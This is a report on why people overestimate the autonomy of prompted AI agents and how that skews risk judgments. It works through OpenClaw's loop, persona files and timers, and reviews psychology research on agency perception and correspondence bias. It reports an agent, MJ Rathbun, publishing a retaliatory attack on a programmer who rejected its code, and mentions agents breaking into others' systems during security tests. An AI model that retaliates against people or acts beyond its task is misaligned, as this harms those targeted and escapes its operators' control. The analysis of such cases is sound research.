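# Why people overestimate the autonomy of prompted AI agents, and what this does to judgments of risk

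## What a prompted agent is and how much it decides for itself

A prompted agent is a language model that runs in a software loop, with tools, on instructions that people wrote. Companies use such agents to write and operate software, and hobbyists run them at home to sort email, keep a calendar or post on social networks. People who watch an agent often credit it with aims and choices that came from somebody's instructions, a file describing its personality, or a timer. This error is called overattribution, which means crediting a system with more autonomy than it had in a given case. People make the opposite error, underattribution, when they call an agent a mere tool even though it did more than anyone told it to.

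Either mistake can lead people to blame the wrong party and fear the wrong risk. To tell which mistake an observer has made, we need to know how the agent runs and have a definition of autonomy precise enough to apply to a single act.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's trained parameters and Σ is the scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model its text, connects it to tools and stores the results.

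OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on one's own machine, is a useful example because most of its scaffold is plain text. Its *Agent Loop* page sets out the order of a run. A message comes in, the software assembles the text the model will see, the model produces output, and the software carries out any tool call in that output (a command, an email, a web search), sends replies, and saves the state. The middle steps repeat. In the notation of *Agentic Software* (2026), the model picks an action based on the current state and the stored memory, and executing the action produces the next state, from which the model picks again. The model generates the logic for these choices during the run, including which command should follow a failed one, without a programmer having written it down. Whatever autonomy the system has starts with these choices.

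At each turn, the model sees mostly files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, lists them: a persona file named SOUL.md, with personality, values and style of speech; an operating manual with rules on when to speak and when to keep quiet; a long-term memory file; daily notes; and descriptions of the tools. The page is inconsistent on whether the software inserts the persona file or the model opens it as its first action because the manual tells it to, but either way the model sees the text at the start. The prompt is all the text that people supply to steer the model, including both standing instructions and one-off requests. The operator is whoever sets up and runs the agent, the user is whoever gives it a task (often the same person), and the developer is the company that trained the model or built the software.

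A run can start with a request or a timer. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates a "proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes, and the owner can edit, disable or delete it. OpenClaw's older documentation includes the message the timer sent, which told the model to read the checklist file if there was one, follow it strictly, and answer with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. If the file was missing, the run still went ahead and the model decided what to do. Someone who gets a message they didn't ask for at three in the morning, and doesn't know about the timer, has good reason to think the agent acted on its own initiative.

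### Four questions and three levels

Autonomy is the extent to which the system, rather than a person, decides an action's goal, means, timing and stopping point. We can assess it for any one action by asking who set the goal, who chose the means, who triggered the action and who could stop it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and assigned each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each human message set off around ten agent actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, so someone watching would mostly see the agent acting, even though the person was still mostly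 choosing the direction. These results depend on a model's classifications, and the study left out non-interactive use, which is where one would look for runs that no person is watching. Still, the split agrees with the general picture of current agents in Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), in which people specify most of the goals and the systems' freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

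Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) defines three levels of autonomy for its experiments on how people assign blame. Autonomy is low when a person sets both the goal and the means, medium when a person sets the goal and the system picks the means, and high when the system picks both.

These levels leave out when an agent runs, which misleads people. An agent can run unattended all night with little autonomy, or have a lot of autonomy and do nothing until someone starts it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a theoretical paper on what makes something an agent, warns that an outside schedule can look like choice if the analyst wrongly counts it among the system's actions.

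Theorists disagree about whether autonomy depends more on who sets a system's goals or on who can intervene. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a system weakly autonomous if it chooses actions under goals set from outside, and strongly autonomous if it sets its own goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) bases autonomy entirely on the power to intervene. Under its definition, a self-driving car is merely "delegated", however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent whose owner wrote every goal but then gave up all authority over how it pursues them is autonomous, whereas the first definition would make it only weakly autonomous. Treating the two questions separately avoids having to choose a definition, since one can say that a person set the agent's goals and that nobody can now intervene.

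### One manifesto, four histories

Suppose a manifesto full of contempt for humanity appears under an agent's name on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch. The manifesto could have come about in at least four ways.

| What happened | Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Who triggered it | Who could stop it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person typed the text and the agent posted it | The person | The person | The person | The person, by not sending it | Low |
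| A person ordered a hostile manifesto | The person | The person, except for the wording | The person | The person, by not asking | Low |
| A persona file read "be rebellious" and a timer fired | The operator, vaguely | The system | The operator's timer | The operator, by switching off the timer | Medium |
| An agent with a neutral persona wrote it on a timer | The system | The system | The operator's timer | The operator, by switching off the timer | High |

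The agent with the persona file is harder to classify. "Be rebellious" doesn't ask for a manifesto, and the operator who wrote it may have wanted nothing more than sarcastic email summaries. The agent turned that trait into a plan to write a manifesto. But the rebellious direction came from a person, and a reader who sees only the manifesto will credit the agent with that too. Even the neutral agent had influences, since models are trained on human writing that includes many rebellious machines, and it could imitate the other posts on the site. The rating of "high" still applies to it because neither influence is a person setting a goal for this post.

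The rows also differ in what it takes to stop a post. In the top two, doing nothing is enough, but in the bottom two a person has to intervene before the post goes out, and they may be asleep at the time.

In one real case, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a long attack on a programmer who had rejected its code for a widely used Python library. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the programmer estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or review, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The operator later came forward anonymously and reported telling the agent to find and fix bugs, blog often about its work, and handle comments without asking. Its persona file included the line "Don't stand down" and called the agent a "scientific programming God". If the operator's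 account is true, a person supplied the broad task and the temperament, the agent chose retaliation as the means, and the operator could have stopped it at any time but left it running for six days after the attack. That is medium autonomy, strongly influenced by the prompt. Saying "the agent did it autonomously" would fairly describe who wrote and published the post, but it would leave out the prompt's effect on the tone.

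### What autonomy leaves open

A capable system is not necessarily autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make while keeping the model, tools and setting fixed. An agent that scores well on every benchmark has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. In practice, people give agents less autonomy than the agents could use. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a Digital Watch news item on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that autonomy in real use is far below what capability tests suggest.

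Whether an agent is conscious is also a separate question. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives an account of agency that does not require humanlike mental states. A robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without humanlike beliefs about the room. So the neutral agent could write its manifesto with high autonomy without feeling contempt for anybody.

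High autonomy does not excuse the people behind an agent either, since leaving it to run unsupervised was their choice. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* allows that an owner who has kept no authority over an agent may still be answerable for it, through law or through responsibility for its design.

### Agency from outside and agency from within

A more radical position would deny that any of the four manifestos came from a real agent. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) argues that genuine agency requires goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning to arise within the system, which it then calls "agentive". A system is only "agentic" if engineers assemble these from outside. OpenClaw seems clearly agentic, since its identity, self-restraint and past are stored in separate files. The learning requirement is especially strict. According to the paper, as quoted by Downes (2026),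 a fuller agency would have the agent update its own parameters from experience, which an agent does not do by rereading its notes at the start of each session.

Much of an agent's behavior depends on its scaffold, the software around the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, reports that the same model behaves differently in different scaffolds. One scaffold gives the model no tools and another gives it 35. The user controls the loop in some scaffolds, while the scaffold or the model controls it in others. Anyone who draws a conclusion about "the AI" from watching one agent is therefore confusing the effects of the model with those of the scaffold.

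A year earlier, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had treated autonomy as a matter of degree rather than drawing a sharp line. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person it works for) dictates, through A.3, where it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. The grade doesn't depend on where the goals are stored, and an agent whose personality comes from a prompt can still work unsupervised for a week with access to someone's passwords.

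It is also hard to separate the operator's decisions from the agent's. Rathbun's persona file included an invitation to revise it, and the programmer could not tell which of the combative lines the operator had written and which the agent had added. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. This applies to persona files: the file is an outside instruction if the agent is defined as the model alone, but it is the agent's character if the agent is defined as the model plus its files.

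Treating autonomy as a matter of degree works better for deciding what happened in a given case. But the scale measures supervision, so it gives the same grade to a persona-driven agent and a self-directed one if their operators leave both alone. *Critique of Agent Model* suggests a useful way to distinguish them, which is to ask whether the behavior would continue if someone deleted the persona file.

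### False alarms and misses

Showing that people overestimate an agent's autonomy requires a benchmark to compare their judgments with. An observer judging whether a system chose its own goal can make a false alarm, by crediting the system with a choice a person made, or a miss, by attributing the system's choice to a person's instruction.

Suppose that agents set their own goal in 10 of 100 hostile posts. A nervous observer calls 40 posts self-directed, including all 10 that are, and so makes 30 false alarms, no misses, and 70 correct judgments. A second observer, who believes that agents are only ever tools, calls none of the posts self-directed and makes no false alarms, 10 misses, and 90 correct judgments. The second observer scores better but will never notice the posts that ought to worry people most. Telling the nervous observer to be more skeptical would reduce false alarms but add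 misses, so reducing both requires better evidence.

The post cannot supply that evidence, because the four manifestos are word for word the same. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* guards against false alarms with null cases, which are systems built so that no choice exists. A sound test should find no choice in them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for impact and oversight, without running the agent. That score shows how much an agent could do unsupervised, but not who wanted a particular post. Establishing that requires the prompt, the logs and the schedule. The programmer whom Rathbun attacked had the agent's public activity and an anonymous operator's word, and so could give only odds on who had wanted the post.

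### Three parts of a risk judgment

People who call an agent dangerous often conflate three judgments: how likely a harm is, where it comes from, and what would prevent it. A mistake about the agent's autonomy is first a mistake about where the harm comes from, and it then affects the other two judgments.

If a person typed the manifesto, the chance of another depends on how many people want to post one, and the site can respond as it does to other trolling. If the persona file produced it, the operator can fix the problem by editing one line. If a neutral agent produced it, other people running the same model may get the same result without asking for it, and the developer has to act. Requiring human approval for each post would have caught the two manifestos triggered by a timer, but not the two that a person wanted.

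The Shamblog argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to anyone except safety researchers, because personalized harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace, whether a person or an agent starts it. That is right for the victim, but less so for anyone who has to decide whether to replace an agent's persona file or its model.

Claims about how likely a harm is also need their own evidence. Caimito's *What an AI Agent Actually Is* (2026), a software consultant's essay, criticizes news coverage in September 2026 for mixing together real break-ins by agents during security tests, odd behavior that developers had seen in training, and a forecast that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. A break-in during a test shows that a harm can happen under those conditions, but not how often it happens elsewhere, and a forecast describes something that has not happened. The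 essay also criticizes readers who dismissed the affair on hearing that the test environment was misconfigured, even though the models had got into other people's systems.

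## What makes people see an agent: movement, timing and language

Most people who watch an agent see only what it does, not its prompt, logs or timer. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s how much behavior it takes for people to see somebody behind it, and they have found that it takes very little. Even a triangle can give people this impression if it moves in a certain way.

### Shapes that move

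Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the first group, 34 women, simply to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw the shapes as living things, usually people (two saw birds), and 19 of them told a connected story.

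The second group, of 36, was told to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Even those who said the other two shapes had provoked it by teasing mostly called it a bully. This is an early example of correspondence bias, the habit of reading character into behavior that the situation largely explains. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, and they no longer agreed on what the characters wanted. One student saw Man escaping from a cell that stood for Fate.

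Heider and Simmel created the plot that viewers saw in their film. They cut the shapes out of cardboard and moved them a short distance between exposures, through a sequence that included a fight, a chase and an escape. A viewer who saw a bully had picked up on something real that the two psychologists had put there. Researchers have also relied heavily on this one film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many were still using the original black-and-white version 75 years later.

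Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) replaced the story with a chase whose directness they could vary. One disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", among similar discs that pursued nothing. The wolf's heading could stray from the straight line to the sheep by up to a set angle, which they called chasing subtlety. People easily spotted the wolf when the angle was zero and it headed straight for the sheep, but spotted it less often as the angle grew.

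In another version, the viewer steers the sheep and tries to get away. Yale Scientific reports that the outcome depends on the wolf's angle of pursuit. An obvious wolf is easy to avoid, and a very subtle one is hard to spot but rarely catches the sheep. The wolf is most dangerous at angles in between, where people have trouble noticing it and it still closes in. When the researchers replaced the discs with arrowheads, people escaped more easily if the arrowheads pointed the way they were traveling than if they pointed sideways or at random. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites work in which shapes on random paths still seemed to be chasing because of the way they faced.

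So people respond to how well the movement fits a target, whatever is producing it. A coding agent that meets an error and tries a second command, then a third, shows a similar fit between action and goal. The in-between wolf suggests that people could also underestimate a system's autonomy if it worked toward a goal indirectly, because they would have little to notice.

None of this is fully automatic, though. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared searching for a chase with searching for two objects of the same color. Each object added to the display slowed the search for a chase about twice as much as it slowed the search for matching colors. People have to look for a chase on a crowded screen rather than noticing it immediately.

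### Machines that answer back

A computer that responds to the observer gives a stronger cue than a moving shape. In experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when they filled in the questionnaire on that same computer than on paper or a different machine, as though they were being polite to it. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* (Lee and Hahn, 2024) uses this finding to distinguish implicit from explicit mind perception. People can treat a machine as if it had a mind even when they sincerely say it doesn't.

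Designers can give a chatbot cues that suggest an agent, as Lee and Hahn did with their own. It followed a script and asked people about a stressful event in their lives. The researchers gave it a human-looking picture and the name Allen, had it say "I", and varied its wording. It also waited one to six seconds before each message, depending on the message's length, while three blinking dots suggested typing. Even so, the 137 participants rated Allen only 2.9 out of 7 on average when asked directly whether it could think, act and feel. Every participant got the same cues, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the dots or the delay contributed.

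Timing may matter more when a machine starts the exchange. The psychologist Justin Barrett counts self-propelled movement among the marks of an agent, and a message that arrives unasked, such as one set off by OpenClaw's timer, looks self-propelled. The closest evidence comes from robots. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that robots seem more caring and socially responsive when they act proactively. That work doesn't settle whether a scheduled message has the same effect on somebody who knows about the schedule.

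Language can also lead people to see an agent in a program. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what a person typed and returned parts of the sentence, often as a question. It had no model of the person or the subject, but users still credited it with understanding. The "ELIZA effect" now means reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify.

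The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that today's chatbots are more than ELIZA with better grammar, because the impression of talking to somebody collapses quickly with ELIZA but goes unchallenged with a language model. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply that models can lose accuracy over long conversations, and that even a coherent conversation doesn't show that the user's beliefs about the speaker are right. Better performance might make the ELIZA effect stronger.

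Freire and colleagues call the tendency to see a person behind language "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could produce long, novel language that fit the context, so such language was good evidence of a person. Descartes thought it was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Language models can now produce it too, and Freire and colleagues warn that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to stop one from seeing a person.

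Fluent text also makes autonomy harder to judge, because the voice is the same, with "I" as the subject, whether an operator dictated a sentence or the model came up with it. The four identical manifestos are an extreme case.

Liew and colleagues also looked at which impressions of a chatbot go together with seeing it as self-directed. They asked 758 people to imagine bringing moral dilemmas to one. Respondents who found chatbots more humanlike, or more alive, also credited them with more agency. Finding them more intelligent made no significant difference. If this result holds up, it suggests that people infer autonomy from lifelikeness and not from competence. But it comes from a survey taken at one time about imagined conversations, and the study defines seeming alive partly as acting from one's own volition, so some of the correlation between seeming alive and agency may come from asking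 nearly the same question twice.

### A mind that plans but does not feel

Perceiving a mind involves more than one judgment. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare two characters at a time, for instance on which was better able to feel some emotion. The survey covered 2,399 people and 18 mental capacities, according to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*. The 13 characters, listed in Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), included a fetus, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot and the respondent.

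The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel, and covers hunger, fear, pain, pride and joy. Agency covers self-control, planning, memory, communication and thought. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people rated the robot moderate in agency and low in experience, the dog the reverse, and an ordinary adult high in both. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites later studies that found one dimension and others that found three.

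People perceive current chatbots much like the 2007 robot. Liew and colleagues summarize the research as showing that people attribute minimal experience and moderate agency to systems like ChatGPT, with more agency than Amazon's Alexa and less than more autonomous AI. They attribute slightly more experience to companion apps such as Replika. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that people attribute agency more readily than experience because they expect machines to compute and plan but think of feeling as what machines lack.

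A representative US survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this. Most people in it attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and heavier users attributed more. The two results are compatible if "some degree" can be tiny. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, people rated ChatGPT from 1, for clearly no conscious experiences, to 100. On a scale like that, someone who answers 5 attributes some experience to ChatGPT but still thinks it has hardly any.

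Studies define "agency" differently. An agent needs planning, memory and communication to follow orders, so a perfectly obedient system could score high on the 2007 dimension. Liew and colleagues define agency more narrowly, as acting from one's own intentions and not merely executing predetermined instructions. Only this narrower definition bears on autonomy as this report defines it. A headline that people see "agency" in chatbots could rest on either definition, and the difference matters because people also base blame partly on perceived agency.

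### Why so little is enough

Barrett developed the best-known explanation while trying to explain belief in gods and spirits. He proposed that people have a hypersensitive agency detection device, a mental mechanism that tends to raise false alarms because misses are much worse. A person may die by missing a predator, but only wastes some energy by mistaking the wind in a bush for one.

Let *p* be the probability that an agent is present, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting as though an agent is present leads to less expected harm whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is best to run whenever the probability of an agent is above 1 in 100, even though nearly all alarms close to that threshold will be false.

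People now apply this theory well beyond religion. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, for example, suggests that an oversensitive detector is probably the main thing that first draws ethicists' attention to AI systems. The theory can be tested, however, because it predicts that frightened people should see more agents that aren't there.

Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested whether threat makes people more likely to detect agents, in six experiments with 233 people. They frightened participants with threatening pictures, horror music or a virtual-reality walk through a dark basement. Participants then looked for a walking figure among moving dots, listened for a voice in white noise, or judged whether geometric shapes were moving on purpose. Each task had correct answers, so the researchers could measure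 sensitivity and response bias separately. Sensitivity is how well people tell agents from noise, calculated as *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations. Response bias is −½[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)], and is positive when people lean toward answering "nobody there".

Threat had no effect on bias in any of the experiments. The basement raised average anxiety ratings from 1.8 to 2.8, but people heard no more phantom voices there than in a virtual desert, and if anything fewer. In every task with a hidden human figure or voice, people leaned toward saying nobody was there, which is the opposite of what an oversensitive detector should produce. Maij and colleagues concede that being alone in a real forest at night may be scarier than anything they could stage, so the theory could still hold for strong fear, but mild fear is more relevant to someone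 reading an unsettling post at a desk.

In the videos of moving shapes, by contrast, people leaned slightly toward seeing intention overall. They saw it in 96% of the videos that showed purposeful movement, 10% of the mechanical ones and 55% of the random ones. This task is the closest to judging an AI agent. In Barrett's account, people first notice that an agent is present and then work out what it believes and wants. People watching OpenClaw don't need the first step, because something clearly sent the email. They still have to judge whether it acted with intention, and people do seem inclined to say yes, although Maij and colleagues urge caution because the lean was small.

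A rival explanation is that people see agents where they expect them. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, gave 74 people the task with the walking figure. They told half of them that 75% of the clips contained a walker and the other half that 25% did. The true figure was 50% for both groups. Those who expected more walkers answered "yes" more often, and the gap was widest when the picture was noisiest, at about one and a half standard deviations. Noise by itself pushed people toward "no", so ambiguity did not make people see agents unless they already expected them. The effect disappeared among the 26 participants who guessed early what the study was about.

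This fits prompted agents better than the predator story does. A person who opens a site that describes itself as a social network for AI agents has in effect received the 75% instruction, and can't see the prompts that would show how much of the agents' behavior was directed. A software engineer who is sure that language models only predict text is closer to someone given the 25% instruction. Szymanek and colleagues point out that such low expectations can make people miss movement that is there.

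Neither theory explains why the same person will talk to a printer one day and not the next. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tried to explain that variation with three factors in *On seeing human* (2007). Their theory predicts that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, as it does when a program has a name and says "I". It also predicts that they do so more when they want to understand and predict what they are dealing with (effectance motivation), and when they are lonely and want company.

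Waytz's later chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* describes the second factor as a desire for control, predictability and understanding. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) adds that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. An agent that misreads an instruction and emails the wrong client gives people a reason to wonder what it wants, whereas one that files the same report every morning does not. If the theory is right, people will most readily credit agents with a will of their own when the agents malfunction, even though a malfunction may involve no more choice than an agent's normal operation.

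### Bad outcomes and quick judgments

Harm also seems to make people more likely to see an agent. Maij and colleagues describe an experiment by Morewedge (2009) that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants were more likely to think they were facing a person rather than a computer when the outcome was bad for them. Maij and colleagues also cite a study in which people saw more intention behind threatening natural events, such as a volcanic eruption, than behind a sunset.

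Morewedge's participants were choosing between a human and a machine, and bad outcomes made them suspect the human. Someone who reads a hostile manifesto on Moltbook can similarly attribute the malice to the agent or to whoever runs it. Read literally, the experiment suggests that readers would suspect the operator, so it doesn't show that people will see a willful AI behind any nasty post. It supports the weaker claim that harm makes people look for someone behind it. Whom they settle on will depend on who is visible, and on Moltbook that is the agent.

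How quickly people judge may matter as well. Rosset (2008) found that people were more likely to say someone had acted on purpose when they had to answer quickly. Rosset explains this by saying that people assume intention by default and need extra thought to recognize an accident. If the same is true for software, a person who skims a headline about an agent deleting a database would first think "it decided to" and would need some effort to get to "it misread the path."

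Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) dispute that people infer intention by default in *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*. Maij and colleagues treat Rosset's view as well supported, but some of their own results fit poorly with a sweeping version of it. Their participants took about a second to judge each video of shapes and still saw intention in only a tenth of the mechanical ones. Rosset was also asking about people, who do most things on purpose, so "intentional" is a sensible first guess. Nobody knows how often the same guess would be right for AI agents. The safest reading is that haste probably makes the error worse where behavior already looks purposeful, but doesn't create the appearance of purpose on its own.

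### When seeing an agent is not a mistake

People who see agents in software aren't necessarily fooling themselves, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the intentional stance shows. To take the stance is to treat a thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett's example, which Freire and colleagues retell, is a chess program. Supposing that the program "wants" to protect its queen is a far more practical way to predict its next move than tracing its code. A person can do this without claiming anything about what the program is really like inside.

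Refusing to see an AI system as an agent can make people worse at predicting what it will do, and it is one way they arrive at underattribution. For example, the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun attacked a programmer who had turned down its code. An onlooker who reasoned that Rathbun wanted its contributions accepted and regarded this programmer as an obstacle would have had some warning of a public complaint, unlike someone who insisted that Rathbun was merely generating text.

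That reasoning doesn't depend on where Rathbun's goals came from. A chess program pursues checkmate, but nobody concludes that it chose to play chess. Overattribution needs a second inference, from "it is pursuing this goal" to "it chose this goal itself", and the experiments in this section hardly test that inference. Heider and Simmel wrote that they were not trying to find out whether their viewers were correct. The surveys of mind perception have no correct answers to compare responses with. The detection tasks do, but they measure whether people can tell if a walker or a voice was present, or if a movement was purposeful, not whether they can tell who supplied the purpose. The experiments show that people make the first judgment easily, on little evidence, and so are often in a position to make the second.

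The intentional stance can fail when somebody changes an agent's instructions. Dennett contrasts it with the design stance, which predicts what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do. If an operator deletes "Don't stand down" from a persona file, an observer who sees combativeness as the agent's own desire will expect it to continue, while one who knows what the file was for will expect it to fade. Fading is more likely, because Freire and colleagues report that the value preferences language models express can be highly sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

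## Why observers discount the prompt

People who expect an agent to stay combative after its operator edits the persona file are showing a form of correspondence bias, which psychologists have studied for decades in how people judge each other. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge the author of a speech or essay who was assigned a side. An agent whose operator has told it what to write is in roughly the same position.

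### Assigned essays

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer to an exam question. The question told the writer to defend Castro, criticize him, or pick a side. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor).

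When the writer had picked a side, the students put the defender of Castro at 59.6 and the critic at 17.4. When the exam question had assigned the side, they put the two writers at 44.1 and 22.9, about half as far apart. If they had thought the assignment fully explained the essay, they would have given both writers about the same score. Their estimates varied far more for the writer who had to defend Castro than for any other. Some students went mainly by the essay, while others ignored it almost entirely because it was assigned.

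Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had overlooked the exam question or doubted that a teacher would set it. They repeated the experiment with 97 students, replacing the exam with a debating team whose adviser assigned the sides. Students who read an assigned defense of Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2, where 7 meant complete freedom, so they understood that the debater had little choice. Their estimates of the debater's own attitude toward Castro still averaged 41.3, compared with 23.7 for a debater assigned the opposite side. Some students first wrote an assigned essay themselves, but this made no consistent difference.

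A third experiment used recorded speeches for and against racial segregation. The speaker received a list of arguments, so that coming up with good ones would no longer suggest conviction. Listeners still inferred that the speaker agreed with the speech, and they extended the inference to topics it never mentioned, such as labor unions and states' rights. Someone who reads an agent's hostile manifesto could likewise infer that the agent agrees with it, and guess from that how the agent would handle a customer's email. Carleton College has collected more than 20 years of its students' responses to a version of the essay task, and the students also rate assigned writers differently depending on which side the essay took.

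### How observers lose sight of the pressure

In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) argue that several distinct errors produce this result. To judge someone's behavior correctly, an observer has to notice the situation, know how people usually act in it, perceive the behavior accurately, and correct any hasty first impression. A failure at any of these steps can lead the observer to attribute the behavior to the person's character.

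Gilbert and Malone suggest that people may attribute behavior to the person mainly because they fail to notice the situation. They describe a mock quiz show in which chance decided who asked the questions and who answered. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, the contestants failed most of them, and onlookers concluded the quizmasters were brighter. An agent's prompt is even easier to miss than the advantage of writing the questions, because readers of a post never see it.

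Publishing every prompt would help, but observers could still misjudge what influenced the agent. People respond to the situation as they understand it. A senator who gives a speech for abortion rights to a women's organization may be pandering, but if the senator mistakenly thinks the audience is a convention of priests, the speech is probably sincere. Similarly, a prompt can influence an agent only if its text reaches the model. If the software failed to load a persona file, an operator who blamed the file for a hostile post would be underestimating the agent's autonomy, because the model never received those words.

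Observers can also know about a pressure but misjudge its strength. In one study, nearly three quarters of students predicted that they would refuse a request to write an essay against their own views, although most people in such experiments comply. Someone who has met only polite chatbots may not realize how readily a model takes on a role when given a one-line prompt. If they expect the model to resist, they will read its compliance as a sign of what it is really like.

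Knowing the situation can even make the error worse. In one experiment that Gilbert and Malone describe, people watched a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Those told beforehand that the topic was sex saw more anxiety in her ambiguous behavior than those told it was politics, and they rated her a more anxious person. People who learned the topic only afterwards rated her less anxious if it was sex than if it was politics, because they allowed for the awkward questions. A reader who has just seen "be rebellious" in a persona file might mistake a mild joke for defiance and conclude that the agent went further than the file required.

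The remaining cause is a failure to correct a first impression. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull demonstrated this in 1988 by showing people a silent video of a woman who looked nervous while talking to a stranger. Subtitles gave the topics, which were either embarrassing, such as sexual fantasies, or ordinary, such as hobbies. Viewers who could concentrate rated her as less anxious by nature when the topics were embarrassing, but viewers who had to rehearse strings of words while watching did not.

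To check that distracted viewers had taken in the subtitles, the researchers had some of them memorize the topics. These viewers knew what the woman was discussing but still failed to use that information. A label on every post that reads "this agent's operator asked for provocative content" might therefore do little for someone skimming a feed, even if they could repeat the label afterwards.

Distraction can also make observers attribute too little to the actor, depending on what they want to know. Gilbert and Malone cite work by Krull (1993) in which people who set out to understand the situation judged the topic first and then, if busy, failed to allow for the woman's personality. An engineer looking for the bad instruction behind an incident has a similar goal, and under time pressure could overlook the model's contribution. In another experiment, people supervising an employee made a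 related mistake by overestimating how much their own monitoring was responsible for the employee's honesty.

None of this shows how often people misjudge behavior in ordinary life. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists build experiments around pressures that people underestimate, because those are the interesting ones.

### A robot gives an assigned speech

Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, used a similar design to compare judgments of a person and a machine. They recruited 267 American adults online and analyzed 231 responses after excluding people who failed a sound or attention check or who opposed legal medical marijuana. Each participant watched a one-minute speech for or against legalizing it. The speaker was either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed to deliver the same script at the same pace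 with similar gestures. Participants read either that the speaker had chosen the position or that someone had assigned it. The speech against legalization took the unpopular position, since about nine in ten Americans favor it.

Participants then rated what the speaker "truly believes", from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it). After the speech in favor, they rated the person and the robot nearly the same, at 5.52 and 5.78. After the speech against, they rated the person 3.89 and the robot 2.56.

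The difference can be measured with partial eta squared, which is the variation in ratings associated with the speech's position divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.21 for the person and 0.58 for the robot, so participants treated the robot's words as a much better guide to its beliefs. They were also more confident about the robot (4.95 out of 7, against 4.42 for the person).

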